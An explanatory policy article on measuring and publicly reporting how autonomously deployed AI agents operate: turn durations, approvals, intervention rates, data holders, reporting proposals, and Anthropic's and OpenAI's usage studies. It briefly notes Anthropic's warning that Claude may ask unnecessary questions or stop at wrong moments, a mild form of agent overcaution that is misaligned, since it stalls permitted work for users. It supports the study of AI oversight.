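# Public reporting of how autonomously deployed AI agents operate

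## What agent autonomy statistics are and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. A model that only answers in text as a chatbot becomes an agent when the software around it lets it edit files, search the web or place an order. Agent autonomy statistics are aggregate figures such as how long agents run without a person stepping in, how often people stop or correct them, and how many actions they take. Companies that build or run agents keep records of what the agents do and can calculate these figures from them. Some companies have voluntarily published a few. It is an open question whether companies should routinely report such figures to regulators or the public, and whether the law should require it.

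Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction or approval in a particular deployment. It differs from capability, which is how well a model does on tests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something a designer can set separately from capability. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, treats autonomy as the joint result of how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. On this view, an agent's autonomy can't be determined from the model alone. Yet most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics.

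### One run of a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a convenient example because its documentation is public and detailed. It consists of a Claude model, which chooses the next step, and a scaffold (Anthropic calls it a "harness"), which gives the model its tools and returns the results. Each request by the model to use a tool is a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers information, acts and checks the result, repeating these steps until it has finished.

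Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether the main program works). The agent runs the tests, searches for the code behind the failure and reads two files. After two minutes it stops to ask whether the program should still accept an old date format. The programmer says yes. The agent edits a file and starts the full set of tests again. The tests are slow, and five minutes in the programmer presses the escape key to cancel the tool call, then types "Run only the date tests." The agent runs them, finds one more error, edits the file, runs them again and, after four minutes, reports that everything passes.

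The whole conversation is one session. It contains three turns, because Anthropic's *Glossary* defines a turn as running from the user's message until Claude finishes responding.

| Statistic | Definition | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Time from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it | 2, 5 and 4 minutes |
| Number of actions | Tool calls, the smallest unit of agent action that companies commonly count | 9, of which 8 ran to the end |
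| Approvals | Actions that a person allowed before the agent took them | 6, 4 or 0, depending on a setting |
| Intervention rate | How often people interrupt, correct or stop the agent, per turn, session or action | 1 in 3 turns, 1 per session or 1 in 9 actions |

The number in the approvals row depends on Claude Code's mode. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command, so here it asks six times. A second mode allows edits and asks only about the four test runs. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions in place of the user, so the programmer would probably approve nothing. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, by default Claude Code required users to approve each action manually. Auto has since become the default for ordinary interactive sessions. A fall in human approvals over the year could therefore reflect the new default,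 even if people's trust in the agent has not changed.

Intervention rates also depend on definitions. A programmer can type a correction without pressing escape, and the agent reads it and continues within the same turn. Whoever calculates the rate has to decide whether this counts as an intervention, and whether answering a question from the agent does.

Even "turn" has no fixed meaning, so two companies could publish turn counts that differ sixfold for identical work. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one software project drawn from its own logs, gives 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns" over 283 sessions, or about six turns per prompt. A turn there is roughly a single step, so the run above would have had around nine turns instead of three. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from an analytics company, uses human input to mark where a turn begins and ends,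 which is much closer to Anthropic's usage.

Turn duration is also only a rough proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. Turns get shorter when the model is faster or when an agent splits the job among several copies working in parallel, and longer when the assignments are harder. A turn timed from start to finish also includes any wait for the programmer's permission, so it can be long even if the agent did almost nothing. Claude Code can produce technical traces that separate time spent waiting for permission from time spent executing. A company could use these to subtract the waiting time, but readers of the published figure would need to know whether it had.

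### Logs, statistics, incident reports and tests

An activity log is the event-by-event record of what one agent did. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can export an entry when the user submits a prompt, for each request to the model, and when a tool finishes, giving the tool's name, whether it succeeded and how many milliseconds it took. Another entry records each permission decision and whether it came from a person or a setting. An identifier links all these events to the prompt that triggered them. An investigator can use such a log to reconstruct a run step by step, but not to tell whether the agent's behaviour is common. The log may not show the reasons for the run either, because the export omits the text of prompts unless an administrator turns it on. Including that text may expose source code, medical details or whatever else the user was working on.

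A statistic covers many events but leaves out that detail. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, makes the same distinction between a metric, a number aggregated over a window of time, and a log, a record of one event. Statistics can show that agents are running longer than they did last spring, or that people intervene less in one industry than in another, but they are poor at showing anything rare. In its study of customers' agents, Anthropic automatically dropped any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. This was done to protect privacy, but it also hid unusual uses. Anthropic also warned that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

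An incident report describes one harmful or dangerous event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that some definitions of an incident cover only actual harm while others include near misses, and that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Incident reports can catch problems that logs miss. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But incident reports lack a denominator, the total activity to compare the count with. Twenty accidental deletions of customer data would be alarming in a thousand agent runs but might be unremarkable in a hundred million. One of the better reasons for wanting autonomy statistics is that they could supply this total.

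Pre-release tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In February 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures are compatible because METR's measures task difficulty in human working time, with no user present and nothing real at stake, while Anthropic's measures elapsed time in ordinary use, where the agent pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it. Unlike usage statistics, tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. But testers cannot foresee what users and deployers will do with a model afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points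 out that they may retrain it, connect it to new tools or put it in a scaffold that makes it better at pursuing goals.

### Who holds the data

As many as five parties can be involved in a deployed AI agent. A developer trains the model, and a cloud company may resell access to it. Another firm may build an agent product on the model, such as a customer service agent, and a bank or hospital may deploy that product for its staff, who are the users. One company can fill several of these roles, and what it can see depends on which roles it fills.

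A model developer can observe an agent most fully when it also makes the product the agent runs in. Anthropic, for example, can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. When other companies' agents call its models through its API, the interface through which outside software sends requests, Anthropic receives the individual requests but cannot reliably link them into sessions. It can count tool calls across thousands of customers, but it cannot determine how long any of those agents ran or whether a person later reviewed their work in another system.

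According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain the content of API conversations by default, except that it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it needs this exception to spot patterns of misuse that are visible only across many requests.

When a cloud company resells a model, the model's developer may see almost none of the usage data. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Claude and other models through Bedrock. AWS runs its own copy of each model there, and the developer cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's replies, according to AWS's *Data protection*. For the recent Claude Fable models, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them itself, without passing them to Anthropic. These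 terms have changed over time. In June 2026, the same page required customers to share that data with Anthropic in order to use Fable 5. The terms also differ for the similarly named "Claude Platform on AWS", a separate product from Bedrock, where Anthropic handles the data.

Claude Code adds a second channel because the program on the user's machine can report usage patterns directly to Anthropic, without any code or file names. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists this reporting as on by default for people who use Anthropic's own API and off by default for those who use Bedrock and the other cloud platforms. When a programmer uses Claude Code through Bedrock with the default settings, Anthropic therefore receives only the host names of web pages that the agent fetches and perhaps a satisfaction rating.

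Organizations further down the chain have data on fewer agents, but in more detail. A firm that runs an agent for its users generally has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, as Chan and colleagues note, though it may choose not to collect the inputs to protect privacy. A bank or hospital that deploys Claude Code can have logs and metrics from every employee's sessions sent to its own collector, and its administrators can stop employees from redirecting them. It also knows things about its own use that no log records, such as whether anyone checked the agent's work before it went to a client. Outside firms hold some data too. Jellyfish has Claude Code telemetry combined with productivity data from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and a website that an agent visits receives only the agent's requests to that site.

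Users see their own sessions in varying detail. Claude Code saves a transcript on the user's machine, by default for 30 days. Many products offer less. Of the 30 deployed agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 either gave users no way to monitor their usage or notified them only when they hit a limit, and six showed summaries of the agent's reasoning without a detailed record of its tool calls. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, any record they have may be the only one.

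### Six choices in any reporting scheme

Anyone designing a scheme for reporting autonomy statistics has to decide who reports, what they report, to whom, how often, whether reporting is required by law or voluntary, and who checks the figures. People designing reporting schemes for online platforms, airlines and self-driving cars have had to make the same decisions.

The supply chain makes it hard to decide who should report. There are few developers, and each serves many customers, but they see only fragments of sessions outside their own products. Deployers see whole sessions, but there are far too many deployers for a regulator to collect data from them all. If both report, the same tool call may appear twice in the data.

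The trouble with "turn" suggests that a reporting scheme needs common definitions before it needs more numbers. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which proposes regular reports by AI developers, warns that social media companies ultimately decide what their transparency reports contain, so the reports vary widely. As for how much detail to collect, Chan suggests in a summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the inputs and outputs, or that collection could be limited to high-stakes fields such as finance and law.

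Statistics on agent autonomy can be reported to audiences other than the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), discussing government systems for reporting harms, lists enforcement agencies, agencies without enforcement powers, other companies and the public as possible recipients of summaries. It notes that some systems accept confidential or anonymised reports so that people are more willing to file them. Confidentiality may encourage more candid reporting, but it leaves outsiders unable to use the figures.

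Reporting frequency matters more for AI agents than for slower-changing technologies. Claude Code's starting mode and Bedrock's data terms both changed during 2026, so an annual average would mix data from before and after each change.

Anthropic says the data in its study exist because it chose to build a way to collect them. A company that publishes by choice can stop, or quietly change a definition. A legal duty to publish would prevent that, but it could also require companies to keep reporting a measure that new products have made meaningless.

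Checking may be the hardest of the six. Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls in its study and validated the results against internal data where it could, but its researchers could not read the underlying records by hand for privacy reasons. To confirm the figures from the raw records, an outside auditor would need more access than the company gave its own researchers.

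## Proposals to report agent activity and the dispute over their use to policy

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They assess three ways of getting this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Statistics could be compiled from all three.

An agent identifier is a label that tells other parties they are dealing with an AI agent. It could be an extra line of text on a request to a bank's computers, or a watermark on an image. The deployer would attach it, with help from the developer. The simplest label shows only that some agent is involved, so it reveals little. A fuller one would point to a particular agent and to an "agent card" listing, for example, its user, its goals and the tools it can use, which could expose what a named person is doing.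 Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics based on identifiers could show governments and the public how much agents operate in high-risk settings. A bank, for instance, could count every labeled payment request, whichever company's model made it. The count would miss agents that click through the bank's website as a person would instead of using the official interface.

In real-time monitoring, the deployer or a tool provider runs software that checks an agent's actions as they happen. It can block an action or pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud. It works best for clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use. It can also compare agents and flag suspicious patterns, such as prices that move together. Because it does not have to store what it checks, it is less intrusive than logging.

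Activity logs are more intrusive because deployers and tool providers would each keep their own. These logs could range from brief summaries to a full record of every action. Chan and colleagues note that some logs may have to outlast the agent, since certain harms appear late and only across many cases. For example, they suggest that if an agent handles a company's hiring over a long period, the worst effects of any bias might become apparent only from how many companies use such agents. To limit the intrusion, they would give each party only the detail it needs. A department studying trends might get only aggregate figures, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing records that identify a user.

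Chan and colleagues also worry that these measures could concentrate power. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented computers has no deployer to label, monitor or log the agent. The cloud company that owns the computers could ask its largest customers to prove that they have such measures, and banks or websites could turn away agents without a label. But a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. And if useful services accepted agents only from certified deployers, people would be under strong pressure to use those deployers, even ones that logged far too much or whose agents worked badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues suggest exploring voluntary standards, which would help show where visibility is worth having before laws require it, although people with bad intentions could ignore them. They do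 not call for any of the three measures to be adopted immediately, and they ask for more research on how to reduce the harms.

### Figures for the public or for governments

In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties non-profit, Nicholas (2024) more directly asks AI companies to publish summary statistics on how people use their products in high-risk fields such as health care, finance and education. Companies could ask experts in each field what they need to know and publish the answers. They could also sort real conversations into groups and publish the common groups, which might reveal uses nobody had thought to ask about. Nicholas also wants companies to publish their methods, and lawmakers to encourage all this by adding it to the voluntary commitments AI companies had already made to governments.

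The proposal covers consumer chatbots but not agents or services sold to businesses. Applying it to agents would change what companies count. For a chatbot, a useful figure might be how many people ask about a disease, although Gabriel Nicholas points out that some of them will be ill, some curious and some testing the model. For an agent, it might be how often agents change patients' records and how often a person approves the change first. Nicholas also co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 study of agents, which counts actions of this kind.

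Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to take the lead on this monitoring. By "interconnected" they mean that a government should be able to link information on which industries build on a model, how people use the resulting products, and what harm follows. They list figures that governments could start requesting, including the volume of AI use by industry, the number of requests that companies decline as misuse, and the degree to which AI products use tools, which helps to assess how autonomously AI could operate.

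Governments could ask companies to provide these figures or compel them to, and Stein and colleagues cite British precedents for both. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregate data from payment companies, and under the Digital Economy Act 2017 it can require businesses to answer its surveys. Asking is quicker and more flexible, but the companies that agree may not be typical.

Since then, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* has supported more transparency about AI's effects after release, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* has concluded that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". Neither conclusion specifies statistics on autonomy. The 2026 proposals that do specify such statistics mostly concern the agents that AI companies use in their own research: *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers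 an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and the reporting standard that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

| Proposal | What companies would report | Who would receive it | By law or by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Agent activity in high-risk settings | Governments and the public | Left open |
| Nicholas | High-risk uses of chatbots | The public | By choice, with encouragement from lawmakers |
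| Stein and colleagues | Use by industry, tool use, misuse and incidents | Governments | Either |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Automation of AI research inside companies | Governments and outside auditors | By law, for policymakers to consider |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Delegation of AI research to agents inside companies | Government in confidence, the public, or both | Voluntary reporting alone unlikely to be enough |

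Reporting to the public and reporting to governments both have drawbacks. Nicholas warns that public reports can turn into marketing when companies control what goes into them. By August 2024, Microsoft was the only company signed up to the government transparency schemes that had released a report, and Nicholas found that the report consisted largely of marketing language and statistics without context. A government can insist on better figures, but Stein and colleagues note that where governments have promised full confidentiality in other industries, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

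### What the figures could show

Statistics on use would make it possible to calculate the rate of incidents, which incident reports alone do not show. Suppose companies report 20 serious incidents in one year and 30 in the next, a 50% rise. If agents made 10 million runs in the first year and 30 million in the second, the rate halved, from two incidents per million runs to one. A regulator who saw only the counts might conclude that agents were becoming more dangerous and tighten the rules.

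The calculation works only if both numbers are accurate and cover the same agents. If companies noticed every incident in the first year but only half in the second, the true number for the second year is 60 and the rate has not changed. Dividing the whole industry's incidents by one company's runs would produce a meaningless rate.

Public records of agent incidents currently lack figures on how much people use the agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. They warn that the collection cannot support estimates of failure rates, partly because it lacks these figures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, add that there is often no consensus even on how to measure single agents' failure rates.

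Statistics on use could also reveal risks before anything goes wrong. Stein and colleagues give the example of recruitment, where one AI system's bias could shut an applicant out of many jobs at once if many employers screen applications with the same few systems. Figures on AI use by industry might show this before anyone had proved discrimination in a particular case. Chan and colleagues fear that people will come to rely on agents for legal or financial matters because hiring a professional is slower or more expensive, and may then find it hard to stop. A financial regulator who saw agents making more payments each quarter, with fewer of them approved by a person, could investigate whether the reliance was justified while firms still had staff who knew how to do the work.

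They could also show that a feared problem is small. Nicholas recalls that parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge of cheating in schools, but early research found that high school students cheated no more than before.

Another argument for reporting is that it would help lawmakers learn which rules on human oversight work. If a law required a person to approve every payment an agent makes, and statistics showed people approving almost all of them within a second, lawmakers would have good reason to suspect that nobody was reading the requests. To find out whether the law prevented any harm, though, they would need incident rates for similar agents with and without the approval step. Statistics on autonomy alone cannot provide those rates, so Stein and colleagues want governments to link data on use with data on incidents.

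Nicholas describes a similar problem with chatbots. After researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. People outside Google didn't know how many users had been asking these questions or what they asked, so they couldn't judge whether the block mostly prevented misinformation or made it harder for people to inform themselves.

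### Objections to reporting

Many of the objections come from people who favour more reporting. Stein and colleagues, for example, list a downside for every figure they suggest.

One problem is that the definitions are unsettled. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the research, gives two formulas for how often people intervene. One averages interventions over tasks, and the other divides total interventions by total steps. If an agent needs help once per task and each task takes 50 steps, the second formula gives a rate of 2%. If tasks later take 100 steps and still need help once each, the first figure stays the same and the second falls to 1%, so a company could publish whichever looked better.

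The survey also counts a manual approval as an intervention, whereas Anthropic treats approvals and interruptions separately. In the coding run described earlier, with Claude Code in manual mode, the programmer approved six of the nine actions and cancelled one. The run therefore had one intervention under Anthropic's approach and seven under the survey's.

Scales of autonomy have the same problem. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An agent has low autonomy if it acts only after a person approves, and medium autonomy if it acts unless a person stops it. Claude Code would rate low in manual mode and medium in auto mode, so a single rating for the product would mean little.

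These are good reasons not to write one formula into a statute, but weaker reasons not to collect any data. A regulator could ask for raw counts of tasks, steps, approvals and interruptions, which anyone could use to calculate either rate. Tool calls are a reasonable place to start, because a developer can count them even in agents that other companies built. Stein and colleagues expect governments to learn by requesting a figure, finding out whether it is useful and revising the request.

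A harder problem is that companies may change their behavior to improve a reported figure once it matters to them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse could give companies a reason to detect less of it. With agents, a company could add approval requests that users click through without reading in order to appear well supervised, or make the stop button harder to find so that its agent appears reliable. Both changes would improve a published figure while making oversight worse.

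Reporting several figures together would make them harder to manipulate. A company could raise its number of approvals by adding approval requests, but if it also had to report approval times, the extra requests would show up as very short times. Confidential reporting would remove some of the temptation, since customers and journalists would not see the figures, though a company would still want to please its regulator. I doubt any choice of figures would remove the problem altogether.

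Averages can also hide rare but dangerous uses. Suppose that of the 20 incidents in 10 million runs, 10 happened in 1 million finance runs and 10 in 9 million software runs. The next year, there are 20 incidents in 1 million finance runs and 10 in 29 million software runs. The overall rate has halved, to 30 in 30 million, but the rate in finance has doubled. Breaking the figures down by industry would reveal this, but not a single hospital using an agent recklessly. Finer breakdowns start to expose individual customers, so monitoring and incident reports are better suited to finding that hospital.

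Reporting also costs money, and much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A firm of ten people needs someone to build the counting system and check the definitions, just as a firm of ten thousand does. The usual way to protect small firms is a size threshold. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply only to developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If lawmakers set a similar threshold for companies that deploy agents, it would also exempt small firms that run risky ones. Chan and colleagues suggest giving priority to tools used in dangerous work, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, which would cover some of these cases.

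Finally, readers may misunderstand the figures. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 8% of the records about AI assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues say that this pattern does not show an effect of autonomy. The registry mixes real accidents and attacks, which usually involve harm, with weaknesses that researchers found and reported, which almost never do. The records on fully autonomous agents contain many more accidents and attacks. A reader who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that full autonomy makes an agent about seven times as dangerous.

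Published statistics would be easy to misread in similar ways. A rise in interruptions could mean that agents are making more errors or that users are paying more attention. Companies can reduce the confusion by explaining their methods, as Nicholas asks. Keeping the figures secret would not prevent misreadings, since people would still draw conclusions from incident counts without knowing how much agents were used overall.

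### Anthropic's view on mandatory oversight

Anthropic's 2026 study includes a recommendation headed "It's too early to mandate specific interaction patterns." The recommendation concerns rules on how people must supervise agents, not compulsory reporting. Anthropic's example is a requirement that a person approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends that policymakers focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in.

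The recommendation is based on a finding about Claude Code. As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. The evidence has limits, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Software is unusually easy to test, so people may need to supervise agents differently in medicine or law. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. A higher interruption rate does not show that people catch the errors that matter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells agents that an approval rule would slow down.

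The same recommendations call on developers to invest in monitoring agents after release, but do not ask for a law requiring them to publish the results. Anthropic's June framework supports mandatory public reporting by large developers, including a risk report at least every six months. Those reports would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but the framework does not list turn durations or intervention rates among their required contents. Neither document takes a position on whether the law should require statistics on agent autonomy.

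## Anthropic's 2026 report on customers' agents and other voluntary usage reports

Anthropic's February 2026 study includes the kinds of figures recommended in these proposals, including how long agents run, how often people interrupt them and how many of their actions cannot be undone. The figures come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents on its public API.

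Anthropic cannot link the API calls into sessions, so it analysed each call separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came with it. As a result, the run lengths come only from Claude Code, which people overwhelmingly use for programming, and the risk estimates come only from the API. Readers therefore can't tell whether the riskiest actions happen in the longest runs.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and a customer service agent makes four to process a refund, the bug fix counts 50 times as much. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample, but its share of the jobs agents did could be much smaller.

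### Run lengths in Claude Code

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. It stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable too. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more. It rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

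The median can stay flat while the longest turns double in length, because it does not depend on how long those turns are. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 turns, of which 99,000 last one minute and 1,000 last 15 minutes. If the long turns double to 30 minutes and nothing else changes, the median is still one minute. The average rises by 13%, and the long turns' share of the agent's total working time rises from 13% to 23%. The company could accurately report either that its typical turn was the same length as before or that its longest turns had doubled in length.

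Anthropic led with the longest turns. Its summary states that "Claude Code is working autonomously for longer", and the median, which stayed flat, appears further down. Digital Watch's news summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, mentions the longest runs but omits the median. A company that wanted to reassure a regulator could have led with the median instead. A legal requirement to report only the typical turn duration would have missed the change, while a requirement to report only the longest would have suggested that everyone's use had changed.

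Neither figure shows what individual users did. Anthropic points out that new users kept joining and were less likely to give the agent much freedom. These new users could have held the median down even if every existing user was letting the agent run longer.

New users may also explain the later fall in the longest turns, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic's other suggestion is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. But if the number of turns also doubled, about twice as many turns passed 42 minutes in February as had passed 45 minutes in January, so the number of very long turns probably rose even though the percentile fell. A regulator would need the total number of turns as well as the percentiles to see this.

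The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is plausible, but the smooth rise is fairly weak evidence for it. People may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, in which case better models alone would produce a smooth rise.

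### Approvals and interruptions

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

The comparison may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would help show whether experience itself changes how people supervise an agent.

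Interruptions are also a poor measure of how often the agent goes wrong. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A report that covered only human interruptions would omit these stops, and a company could lower its interruption rate by training its agent to ask more questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask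 unnecessary questions.

### Risk and human involvement on the API

For the API calls, Anthropic asked Claude to judge from the context whether a person was involved and what could go wrong. By these estimates, 73% of tool calls involved a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

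The 73% could be too high or too low. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications, they found that some recorded human involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But customers may have people review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

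The overall figure also combines tasks of different difficulty. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, where the work is hardest to check. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The main text of the study does not give the API's total traffic, so readers can't work out how many irreversible actions Claude takes in a week. A routine email counts as irreversible, so the figure also doesn't show how many of the actions were serious.

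Anthropic also had Claude score each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Among the examples it published, the riskiest group involved hiding code in software to steal API keys (the passwords that programs use), which averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged only 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy.

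Anthropic believes that many of the apparent thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether the trades went through. A regulator who received only the scores might spend months investigating a customer's tests. Customers would usually know which runs were tests, so deployers could report how many of the actions were real more accurately than developers could.

### Automation in the Economic Index

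Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use Claude for. The index sorts conversations into two broad types, automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task and gives little further input, or asks only for adjustments to the result. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something.

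In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of businesses' API use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chatbot site. Augmentation on Claude.ai then rose from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

The API figures changed more. *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), reported that automation on the API had decreased sharply. It would be odd if businesses had started delegating less while agents were spreading. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, which seems likely. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the API traffic in the sample, and it splits a coding job into many small requests, each of which Anthropic labels as a separate task. A request from the middle of a long run may look like one step in a collaboration,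 even if the user is away.

Automation is also different from autonomy. Someone who tells Claude to "translate this document" hands over the whole task, so it counts as automation in the index, but the text leaves Claude little to decide. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided on its own, and translations scored among the lowest.

On this scale, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in ordinary chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. When Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models, the gap was still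 0.26 points. This is good evidence for Anthropic's view that autonomy depends on the product as well as the model.

The June edition combines Cowork with ordinary chat in these comparisons, so readers can't see how much people delegate to Cowork itself. Its text also omits the overall split between automation and augmentation that earlier editions reported.

Findings from two of Anthropic's own reports seem to conflict but can both be true, because the reports measured different behaviour and defined experience differently. The February study, which measured experience by number of sessions, found that experienced users of Claude Code approved more actions automatically. The March edition, published five weeks later, measured experience by months since signing up. It found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand Claude a whole task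 in one instruction. A company required to report "delegation by experienced users" could therefore choose whichever result it preferred.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures autonomy by who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

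Turn duration does not measure this difference. An agent that spends 40 minutes carrying out its user's detailed plan may have less autonomy than one that spends two minutes choosing what to build.

Anthropic also found that Claude took an average of about 10 actions after each prompt. The average was about eight in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made most of the planning decisions. But prompts from users who seemed expert in the task led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices. A high number of actions per prompt may therefore reflect clear instructions rather than an inattentive user.

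### OpenAI's reports on Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It covers individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own workers, who use Codex far more heavily than customers do. All six authors were OpenAI staff or paid contractors.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent Codex at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from the requests of a 0.1% sample of individual users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The paper calls the estimates "directional rather than exact". They are based on what users requested, which Codex may not have completed.

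The share of people who make "at least one" long request also rises when people use Codex more. If one request in 100 is long, someone who sends 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one long one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. More frequent use would explain the whole increase only if people sent about 14 times as many requests, so requests probably did get longer. The proportion of all requests that are long would have been a clearer measure.

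OpenAI's figures on running several agents at once look contradictory. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), which draws on another OpenAI report, reports that over 60% of users run Codex tasks simultaneously at some point in the day. But Johnston and colleagues found that 64% of individual users and 67% of organisational users never did so in a whole week.

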